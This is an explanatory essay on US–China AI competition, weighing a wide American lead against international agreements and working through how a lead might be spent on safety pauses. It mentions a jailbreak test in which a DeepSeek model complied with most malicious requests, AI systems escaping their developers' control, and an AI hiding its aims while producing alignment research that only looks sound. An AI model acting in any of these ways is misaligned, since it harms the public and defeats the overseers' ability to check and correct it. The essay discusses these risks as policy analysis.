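# Keeping a wide AI lead as an alternative to international agreements

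## What would it mean to keep a wide AI lead, and what is the alternative?

The United States and China are the only countries with well-funded companies at or near the front of AI development, and the American companies are ahead. Some people want the United States to widen that lead and hold it, so that a democracy, or a coalition of democracies, sets the terms on which the most powerful AI is introduced. Others want the leading states to agree on limits, because they think rivals catch up too quickly for any lead to last.

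The disagreement arises because many of the people who build AI have two conflicting fears. Fear of their own technology makes them want to go slowly, so that testing and safeguards can keep up, while fear of a rival makes them want to go fast. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still held that authoritarian states must not get there first and that development must slow down. President Trump gives far more weight to the threat from a rival. He opposes a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

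Bostrom (2017) warned in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* that a tighter race makes it more likely that a developer cannot both win and use any safety method that takes time or reduces performance. If a round of safety tests takes three months, a developer six months ahead can run the tests and still be first, but a developer one month ahead would be overtaken. A wide lead therefore seems to let the leader be careful without losing the race. An agreement is an alternative because developers would not need a lead to be careful if their rivals slowed down too.

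### How a lead arises and how it shrinks

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time. A lead is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the rival reaching it. In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1, its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem in many steps before it answers. Measured by release date, OpenAI had a four-month lead on that capability over the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a model of the same kind called R1 (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

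Release dates can understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. It adds roughly two months because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. A seven-month gap would also represent more progress now than in 2023 if AI has been speeding up AI research since the summer of 2026, as Amodei believes.

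A lead comes mostly from compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, which advanced chips supply. In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the company attributes most past gains in capability to simply using more compute. Algorithmic progress adds to this: better training methods draw the same capability from less compute. The two feed each other, since a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more methods, and Anthropic expects a lead in compute to grow into a durable lead in models for that reason. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that its proposals would hold back, so its forecasts deserve some caution.)

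A wide lead is hard to keep because methods spread to competitors. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors who reject the idea that AI development is a race, conclude that a leader who speeds up often causes its competitors to speed up too.

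A pursuer can also learn directly from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies did this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. ChinaTalk uses a broader term, "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. Drafting includes distillation, stolen secrets, research gossip and buying training data later for much less than the leader paid. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it had nobody to follow.

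A leading developer sometimes gives its model away by making it open-weight, which means publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can run and alter it. Publication immediately ends any lead the developer had over other users of that model. The developer also loses control over how the model is used, because users can remove the safeguards.

### What may lie at the end of it

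How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how capable AI becomes. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some people expect it to give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a military or economic edge that no rival can counter. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term more strictly, as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Under this definition, whether a technology is enough depends on the circumstances, so one that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

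In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two conditions for this kind of advantage in war. The gain in power must be sudden, because rivals would match a gradual gain with projects of their own. It must also undo nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons cannot be dominated. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks powerful AI might meet the second condition, for instance by finding nuclear submarines or attacking the satellites that watch for missile launches. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to any network that an attacker could enter. Someone who agrees with them on this will think a lead is useful but not worth very large risks.

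The first owner of superintelligence might also fail to control it. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, consider this the default result of building superintelligence soon. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely if they take enough care. On either view, a system that escapes its American developer endangers Americans and Chinese alike, so a lead can at most provide time to prevent the escape.

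### Ahead in what?

A country can lead in chips, models, the adoption of AI across its economy, or military use without leading in all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay from November 2025, divides the contest into compute, models and applications. It estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute, which it equates to a lead of one to two years, and it expects this advantage to carry over to models. It thinks China is more likely to dominate applications, because China already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing. According to the essay, Chinese planners accept that their models will trail for about a decade and plan to compensate by putting those models into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner.

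Anthropic divides the competition slightly differently, into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability through the economic upheaval that AI may bring. It ranks intelligence first but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by spreading them faster through its economy and security services and by selling them cheaply around the world. China has already done well on distribution. Kumari cites a report in *Fortune* that Chinese open models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in the previous year on Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, more than the American share.

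These leads also differ in how long they last. Leaders in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on chips, have kept their position for decades. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to the factories, capital and craft knowledge that a rival would need and could not get from a research paper. Amodei puts China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, while Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models behind by "several months or more". Claims that America is years ahead and claims that it is months ahead may therefore both be right, since the first may be about chips and the second about models.

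The step from models to military power is the least certain. Anthropic expects a government to field a new capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drones, within weeks of getting it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why model capability should count as decisive and manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances as secondary. Katzke and Futerman offer a partial answer, which is that a lead of a few months would be decisive only if there were a sudden jump in AI. If AI instead spreads gradually through economies, as the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did, rivals could probably stay roughly level in military strength.

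### Ahead of whom?

The gap between two countries also differs from the gap between two companies. The top-ranked American developer changes almost monthly, so a company that paused for half a year would probably lose its customers to an American competitor before any Chinese company caught up. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), an explainer from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that every week one company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. It notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

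A country may thus have a comfortable lead that none of its companies is free to use to slow down. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. This would count as pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI above a stated capability develops). It would remove the pressure from domestic competitors but not from foreign ones. According to Kumari, Amodei accepts that Chinese projects could pass American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead.

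A careful company that races to the front to set an example may also leave everyone less time to prepare. Amodei argues that the leading company has the most influence over other companies' safety practices, but admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

### The two strategies

A wide-lead strategy aims to build and keep a large lead in AI by advancing fast, holding the rival back, or both. Anthropic's version seeks a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028, through tighter export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad), action against distillation, and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Anthropic argues that with such a lead, democracies could shape the rules for AI and negotiate on favourable terms, and their companies would feel less pressure to skip safety measures. Amodei's entente strategy would give the lead to a coalition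 of democracies. In the most ambitious version, the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. According to Barnett and Scher, such a project would have to stay ahead, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, avoid war, keep control of its own systems, turn its capability into a decisive advantage, and prevent a seizure of power at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can seek a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence, so objections to that race do not automatically apply to every form of lead.

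Under an agreement, the leading states would limit development together and check each other's compliance. The limits could be as narrow as a ban on certain dangerous uses or as broad as the worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher favour. Katzke and Futerman explain why rivals might want this by comparing two situations from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on a promise to stop. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only because it expects the other to race. They consider superintelligence a trust dilemma, since a race could end in war or loss of control even for the side in front. Verification is then the most important part of an agreement, because it removes each side's reason to expect the other to race. The argument holds only as long as governments believe in those dangers,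 because a government that expects to win safely would do better by racing whatever its rival does. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI is much harder to reach than narrow agreements, because the incentive to break it could be enormous.

Three other strategies fall between these two: using a lead to bargain for an agreement, slowing down alone in the hope that a follower with less to copy will slow down too, and deterring any project from getting too far ahead by threatening to sabotage it.

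The choice among these depends on how long a lead lasts, how much time safety work needs, and whether the leader would use the time for it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spent it on making the models safe. A seven-month lead would be too short for that, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for might be enough. Barnett and Scher think that a halt could have to last for decades, and no lead over a capable rival is likely to last that long. Even with an ample lead, the leader would have to choose to slow down, because a developer two years ahead that keeps going at full speed faces the dangers no later than one with a rival close behind.

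## Who proposes keeping a wide lead, and what is it for?

Time for safety work is only one reason to want a wide lead. Some people want democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced. Others want early warning of what a hostile government could do with it, and the US government mainly wants the economic and military benefits of being first. The purpose affects how long the lead has to be and what the leader does with it, since a country that mainly wants export markets, for example, never has to slow its AI development.

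### Setting the terms: Amodei's entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about AI's potential benefits, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in "powerful AI". He called this an entente strategy (an entente is an understanding between states that falls short of a formal alliance). By powerful AI he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. He writes there and in *The Adolescence of Technology* that millions of copies of such a model would run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

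Amodei fears that authoritarian states with powerful AI might overpower the democracies and might use it to repress their own people more thoroughly. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy, because AI also improves propaganda and surveillance. He points out that American policymakers once believed trade would liberalise China, and that it did not. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. In this essay, he does not include keeping control of the AI itself among the entente's aims.

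In this strategy, the coalition first gains a lead by securing its own supply chain for AI, scaling up its models quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It then uses its AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in return for their support. As countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by accepting the same bargain, in which they stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

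That last step depends on whether a rival such as China comes to prefer joining the coalition to holding out. It has less reason to hold out as it loses chips, trading partners and any hope of winning a war, and more reason to join as the benefits grow. If it joins, the coalition gets what it wants without fighting. But the rival must also believe that the benefits will still arrive after it has stopped competing, when it would have the least power to insist on them. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy would require "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance rewards and pressure.

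Another part of the essay makes the bargain harder for Beijing to accept. Amodei hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to open channels of information that autocracies cannot block, and he imagines an AI adviser in every dissident's pocket. He expects this to make the world gradually more democratic. China's ruling party could reasonably conclude that accepting the bargain would mean slowly losing power.

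Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and around that time the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote of a final triumph of liberal democracy. Amodei wants to make that moment last, though he says democracy's triumph is not guaranteed and perhaps not even likely. He also says the coalition's advantage in AI might be only temporary, and that the democracies "may be able to" make it durable.

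Turning a temporary advantage into a durable one takes time, and the 1991 comparison doesn't show how much. If the gap is seven months, as Epoch AI estimates, the coalition would have that long after building a model before its rival had a similar one. In that time it would have to turn the model into military strength, recruit supporters and start delivering benefits. It could do this only if each new model extended the advantage before the rival matched the old one, or if the first few months of powerful AI were enough to make the advantage last.

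Amodei spelled out the coalition's rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he wrote after the spring of 2026. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another with AI, for instance by jointly ensuring they had enough drones and cyberdefences, and they could align their rules for approving medicines so that new drugs reached patients sooner. The plan now includes safety, as members would also coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Each state would keep authority over its own affairs.

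The coalition would begin with democracies and then admit less friendly states that met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. That would be a major concession for China, whose security agencies, according to Anthropic, already run a system of facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications in Xinjiang. Amodei would like the whole world to join, but he wants the coalition to contain and outcompete any governments that stay outside.

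The later essay also gives some idea of how large a lead Amodei means by military superiority. He thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. Three years is much longer than the current US lead, and longer than the lead his company hopes to achieve.

### Breathing room: Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic discussed keeping a wide AI lead in a May 2026 paper. The company expects transformative AI by 2028, and the paper describes two scenarios for that year, based on different decisions by the US government in 2026.

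In the first version, Washington has taken the measures Anthropic recommends, and the American lead is 12 to 24 months and growing. When an American company releases a model with a major new capability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls this interval "critical breathing room" for democracies to set rules and norms. American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. Because the United States is ahead, other countries want to work with it, and their business and talent help it stay ahead.

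In the second version, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Anthropic's summary warns that China could even overtake America, but in the scenario itself Chinese models are still a few months behind, close to where they are today. China makes up for this with faster adoption and cheap exports, which win Beijing influence in poorer countries. Its hackers also get deeper into American infrastructure.

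The danger Anthropic describes is largely that the present gap will persist while AI becomes much more powerful. A lead of a few months may matter little with chatbots, but a rival that far behind would still have a formidable tool once AI systems can run a research laboratory or a cyber campaign.

Anthropic's safety argument is that a close race tempts companies to skip precautions and may make governments hesitate over new rules for fear of falling behind. Amodei uses the term buffer for the part of a lead that a developer can give up to work carefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a "healthy lead" for much the same reason.

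Anthropic's evidence is about the safety practices of Chinese companies. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of last year, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several systems with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

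These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese company reaching a dangerous capability first. They are weaker support for the claim about close races, because they compare two countries at one time. Testing that claim would require evidence on whether the same companies become more careful when their lead grows and less careful when it shrinks.

Anthropic also argues that a large lead would help diplomacy. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In the first scenario, the United States has leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. The paper does not describe a bargain like the one in the entente strategy, so it is less clear what China would get for cooperating. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it does not expect either side to win for good. On that view, the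 United States would have to keep renewing its lead for as long as it wanted the leverage.

Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in most of the paper's proposals. Action against distillation would protect its products. Government support for American AI exports would enlarge its market, and in the favourable scenario its Chinese competitors have lost most of their market. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, held a few months after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei said that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to go "toe to toe" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in engineering, that this worried him, and that export controls were "quite essential".

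The argument for a wide lead could be correct even though it serves Anthropic's interests, and Amodei has also asked for rules that would cost the company money, including compulsory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release. But Anthropic's forecast that a lead in compute will grow into a durable lead in AI is the part of the case that most favours its business, so it needs support from people who do not sell models.

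### Dominance: the US government's version

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* that it could establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The new administration adopted the goal of an AI lead but has put much less weight on using it for safety.

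An executive order that Trump signed in January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, followed in July. In it, the administration argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan calls for speeding up innovation, partly by removing regulation, and for building the data centres and power supply that AI needs. It also calls for selling American AI to allies and tightening the enforcement of export controls on chips against adversaries.

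The plan recommends research into how models reach their answers and how people can control them, and it calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. But it proposes no pause or slower pace, and it sets no number of months of lead that would be enough for American companies to pause or slow down. Under a strategy of dominance, a company that spends a month on extra testing loses that month to its rival, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown fits this view. Anthropic and Amodei see making time for such testing as part of the purpose of a lead.

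Efforts to hold China back began before the plan. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, dates the first controls on chip-making equipment for China to 2019 and the controls on AI chips to 2022, with further tightening in each of the next three years. Both Republican and Democratic administrations have used these controls. Anthropic says the White House science office has published a memo on distillation since the plan appeared. Amodei has welcomed a more recent executive order as a small step towards a greater government role in AI, but he wants binding tests that go further.

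The administration and its supporters in the AI industry do not fully agree on what kind of technology AI is. The Action Plan promotes exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and software that a country can buy together. Anthropic praises this because it would keep Chinese systems out of foreign markets. But Amodei, without naming the administration, criticises treating AI as a tool of trade policy. He thinks AI will reshape relations between states at least as much as nuclear weapons did.

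This disagreement affects the case for selling chips to China. Sales may look attractive if a lead means market share, because they bring in money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. But if a lead means military and scientific power, the same sales give a rival the main AI input it lacks. The word "dominance" covers both meanings, so using it doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict.

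Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe the Action Plan as a set of short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. They argue that few people are working on a full national strategy for the changes AI will bring. A government can know how to stay ahead in models without having decided what the lead is for.

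### Early warning and defence

Mazarr and Agachi wrote their paper for RAND, an American research institute that has long advised the US government on defence. In 2024 Amodei said that "entente" was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly his strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark also attributes the name to Amodei and RAND in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He says other people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and he thinks it would damage American security.

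RAND's researchers do not all recommend the same course. *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* comes close to the entente idea, since it urges the United States to work with Japan so that China does not dominate advanced AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' military AI, so that it avoids disaster however the technology develops. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

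*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution essay, proposes that the United States and its allies secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The purpose is partly defensive. The four authors mainly fear that an enemy might find a use for AI that the democracies had not foreseen and could not stop. One of the four was Jason Matheny, RAND's president, whom Amodei later thanked for comments on his 2026 essay.

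Governments in the coalition would study what the worst people and regimes could do with the most advanced models, including models a hostile state had built in an unfamiliar way, and how people might lose control of a highly capable system. The countermeasures would probably need advanced AI. Zelikow and colleagues compare this with vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle the dangerous germs they want to defeat. A coalition with inferior models would have trouble seeing threats and building defences against them.

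A lead meant to give defenders time is long enough if they can find a dangerous capability and protect themselves before an enemy has it. Anthropic gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The lead that defenders need varies with the threat. Repairing many faults in a browser took a few weeks, but a defence that needed new factories or a tested vaccine would take much longer.

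Zelikow and colleagues propose a coalition with a smaller core than Amodei's, made up of countries that are "ready, willing, and able" to share intelligence and build defences. Around this core they place a group of chip and AI suppliers with their own responsibilities, then a wider network of government AI safety institutes, and then services to the rest of the world. They take no position on how soon AGI will arrive, and they warned even in 2024 that Americans were too complacent about the size of their lead.

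### Something to bargain with

A leader can also use its advantage to offer other countries benefits in exchange for cooperation. The model is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, in which he offered to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while reducing its dangers. Amodei cites the speech as a parallel for the incentive he proposes. O'Keefe had already based a proposal on it in *Chips for Peace* (2024), in which the United States and its democratic allies lead in AI and use that position for the security and prosperity of the world.

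*Sharing the AI Windfall* goes further towards an agreement. It suggests that the US government could offer other countries money, or monitored access to the best private models, in return for signing international agreements on AI. Countries could earn these benefits by accepting limits that also served their own interests, rather than by supporting one side as in the entente strategy, and a rival would not have to concede defeat.

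The value of such an offer still depends on how wide the lead is. If a free open-weight model is only a few months behind, most governments will not give up much for monitored access to the best one. Money would keep its value, but a leader whose rivals had caught up would have less to share. Recipients might also prefer a weaker model that they control, because the leader could later withdraw access to its own.

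### The main proposals compared

Only Anthropic gives a target in months. The others want an advantage but don't say how large it must be, so it is hard to judge whether the United States already has it.

| Proposal | Who leads | By how much | Means | Purpose | Offer to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entente strategy, Amodei | A coalition of democracies | A clear advantage, perhaps temporary | Secure supply chain, fast scaling, denial of chips, military superiority, shared benefits | Set the terms for powerful AI and protect democracies | A share of the benefits, and peace, if it stops competing |
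| *2028*, Anthropic | The United States and its allies | 12 to 24 months by 2028 | Tighter export controls, action against distillation, faster adoption, exports | Set rules and norms, and relieve the pressure to skip safety work | Talks on AI safety; no detailed bargain |
| AI Action Plan, US government | The United States | No figure | Less regulation, more data centres and power, exports to allies, chip controls | Dominance, for its economic and military benefits | None in the plan |
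| Coalition defence, Zelikow and colleagues | The United States and capable allies | No figure | Shared threat assessment, joint work with companies, countermeasures | Avoid surprise by hostile states and loss of control | No specific bargain; wider cooperation outside the core group |

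## How could a lead be spent on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei have both described how a leader could give up part of its lead for safety, and both gave rough numbers. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) compared a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months. He thought the longer lead would leave "a reasonable margin to get safety right", but that with the shorter one, the United States and China would each be too afraid of coming second to stop and check its systems.

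His main worry is the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better successors far faster than people could. He thinks this could take AI from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. Methods that control the early systems might fail on the later ones, so the leader might need to stop partway for six months to make sure it was still in control. With what he calls a "healthy lead", say two years, it could do this and still be first. During the pause, researchers could work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), the leader could build defences against weapons that AI had just made possible, and officials would have longer to make decisions. The leader could also use part of its lead without pausing, by moving much of its compute from capability research to alignment research.

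Amodei gave a similar example in early 2025, when ChinaTalk interviewed him shortly after DeepSeek released R1. If the United States were two years ahead of China, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making sure that its own AI was safe. If the two countries were level, he said, Americans would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. He admitted that the plan might be futile. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that democracies can "spend" a buffer on building powerful AI more carefully, though he expected only a "slight moderation" in AI development.

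Both men favour this plan partly because they doubt that a treaty would work. Aschenbrenner calls a treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it, and each would fear that the other was about to. Amodei told ChinaTalk that two rival superpowers would not pause without compelling evidence that AI threatened them both, and that people who want a pause should start by finding that evidence. In January 2026 he still called a substantial slowdown untenable, but later that year he argued for one.

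### Why Amodei prefers to hold the rival back

Amodei thinks the United States will have to speed up as well as hold China back, but he points out that the more it speeds up, the less time it has to be careful. Export controls widen its lead over China without reducing that time.

Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous capability in 36 months and Chinese companies in 43, a lead of seven months. If the American companies speed up and get there in 24 months, their lead grows to 19 months, provided the Chinese companies don't speed up too. The American companies can then spend 12 months on safety before going further, but that takes them to month 36, when they would have reached the capability anyway. The rest of the world has had no more time to prepare than if they had not sped up.

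If export controls instead delay the Chinese companies by 12 months, to month 55, the American lead again grows to 19 months. This time the Americans can spend 12 months on safety, finish in month 48 and still be seven months ahead, which gives everyone an extra year before either side finishes.

The advantage of speeding up and then stopping is that the 12 months of safety work come at the end, when researchers can study a nearly dangerous system instead of guessing what it will be like. But the plan works only if the leader stops, and a leader that has just spent two years speeding up may not want to.

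Amodei does not expect controls to hold China back permanently. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese chip-makers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. So the buffer only has to last a few years. This leaves open whether controls can produce a delay that long, and whether companies in the leading country would let each other use it. Amodei's answer to the second question is a law that binds all of those companies.

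### When can a leader afford a delay?

The argument has four premises:

1. The leader is L months ahead of its rival when it reaches the dangerous capability.
2. Making AI safe at that point delays the leader by s months.
3. Each month of delay costs the leader k months of its lead.
4. The leader must stay at least m months ahead to keep whatever it wanted the lead for.

If all four hold, the leader can afford to be careful when

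s·k ≤ L − m

The left side is the part of the lead that the delay uses up. The right side is the buffer.

The simplest assumption is that k equals 1, so the rival keeps moving at its usual speed while the leader stands still. The value could be lower if the rival slows down because it has less to copy from the leader. It could be higher if the rival sees a chance to win and spends more on its own AI. The table shows how much of each lead remains after a six-month delay. Amodei imagined the 24-month lead, seven months is Epoch AI's average for the present gap, and four months is the time between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

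| Lead before the delay | Lead afterwards if k = 1 | Lead afterwards if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 months | None: the rival is 2 months ahead | 1 month |

The two-year lead is easily long enough for the delay. The seven-month lead is long enough only if the leader accepts being one month ahead afterwards, and the four-month lead only if the rival slows down too.

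How much of its lead the leader has to keep depends on what the lead is for. Someone who only wants the first superintelligence to be a safe American one might accept an m of a month or two. Aschenbrenner also wants to offer China a bargain once it is clear that the United States will win. The bargain would be much like the one in Amodei's entente strategy and would include safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. For China to accept, the American lead must still look unbeatable after the six months of safety work, so m might be a year or more.

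Aschenbrenner also thinks that a lead of mere months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. This could be a reason to spend almost the whole lead, since a small remaining margin would be enough to win. But it makes overestimating the lead much more dangerous. If the American government believed it was seven months ahead when it was really four, a six-month pause would leave it two months behind, and on Aschenbrenner's view that gap might be decisive. A cautious leader would therefore add a reserve to m for uncertainty about the size of its lead, and a seven-month lead has little room for one.

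Pauses also use up the lead. If k is 1, two six-month pauses shorten it by 12 months, and the leader can regain that time only by moving faster than its rival between pauses. A country with a 24-month lead that insisted on staying six months ahead could take three such pauses in all. If each new generation of AI needed its own pause, the lead might run out while new generations were still dangerous.

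The relevant lead is the one at the start of the pause, which may be shorter than today's. A rival that is 12 months behind at its present speed will catch up in less than 12 months if it automates its AI research along the way.

### How long does safety work take?

The argument also depends on s, and estimates of it run from days to decades.

The lowest figures are for ordinary safety rules, such as the laws that California and New York passed in 2025. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that such rules would add 1 to 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do the same work itself. He put the cost of training GPT-6, then a future model, at $25 billion to $75 billion,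 so the tests would add at most about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent instead. He added another 1 per cent for rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander then applied this to America's tenfold advantage in compute. If training becomes 2 per cent more expensive, a company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best can train one about 9.8 times larger. Alexander assumes the tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. If each equal percentage change in compute is worth the same amount of time, the lead shrinks by three to six days.

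Even a lead of a few months could cover that. Alexander concedes that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such burdens. By the same arithmetic, ten rules that each added 10 per cent would cause a delay of five to ten months, about the whole of the present gap. His method also treats safety as a money cost, but a company cannot always buy back lost time, such as a month spent waiting for a cheap test to finish.

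Some precautions take up some of the leader's time but may still lengthen its lead, because they make it harder for the rival to catch up. Aschenbrenner thinks security measures that would slow American research by 10 per cent would be well worth it, because the United States would keep most of its advantage in algorithms instead of letting China steal all of it. Alexander makes a similar point about California's law, which requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft.

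A pause to make sure a much more capable system is safe would take longer. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both suggest six months, but neither derives the figure. Aschenbrenner's best reason for thinking a short pause could be enough is that AI systems would do much of the work. He expects automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into one year. If alignment research sped up as much, six months of it would equal about five years at today's speed.

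But people would have to judge the results. Aschenbrenner himself compares people supervising superhuman AI to first-graders supervising someone with several doctorates. A system hiding its aims could produce alignment research that looked good but did not work. So six months could be plenty or useless, depending on whether people find a reliable way to check what the AI tells them.

Others who have tried to plan for a short delay are less hopeful. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, a safety researcher imagines a company that expects to build AGI by 2027, is ready to follow his advice, and will accept a delay of at most three months. He lists some measures but does not think they are anywhere near sufficient. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* imagines a developer called Magma that is within a few months of the frontier. Vastly superhuman AI might arrive within a year after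 AI research is automated, and Magma does not know how difficult safety will be.

A real leader would probably be in Magma's position, so it would have to start using up its lead before it knew the value of s. If the problem was still unsolved after a six-month pause, the leader could go ahead anyway or let its rival overtake it. The pause would still have been useful if it had produced clear enough evidence of the danger to persuade the rival to stop too. Amodei said this kind of evidence might change China's position.

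Barnett and Scher give the longest estimate, that a halt might have to last for decades. Even a leader willing to use up its entire 24-month lead could halt for two decades (240 months) only if k were 0.1 or less, meaning that the rival almost stopped whenever the leader did. A rival is unlikely to do that for 20 years without some kind of agreement.

A wide lead is most useful if safety work requires a delay of between a few months and two years, since the current lead already covers a delay of a few days.

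### What happens when the rival can choose too?

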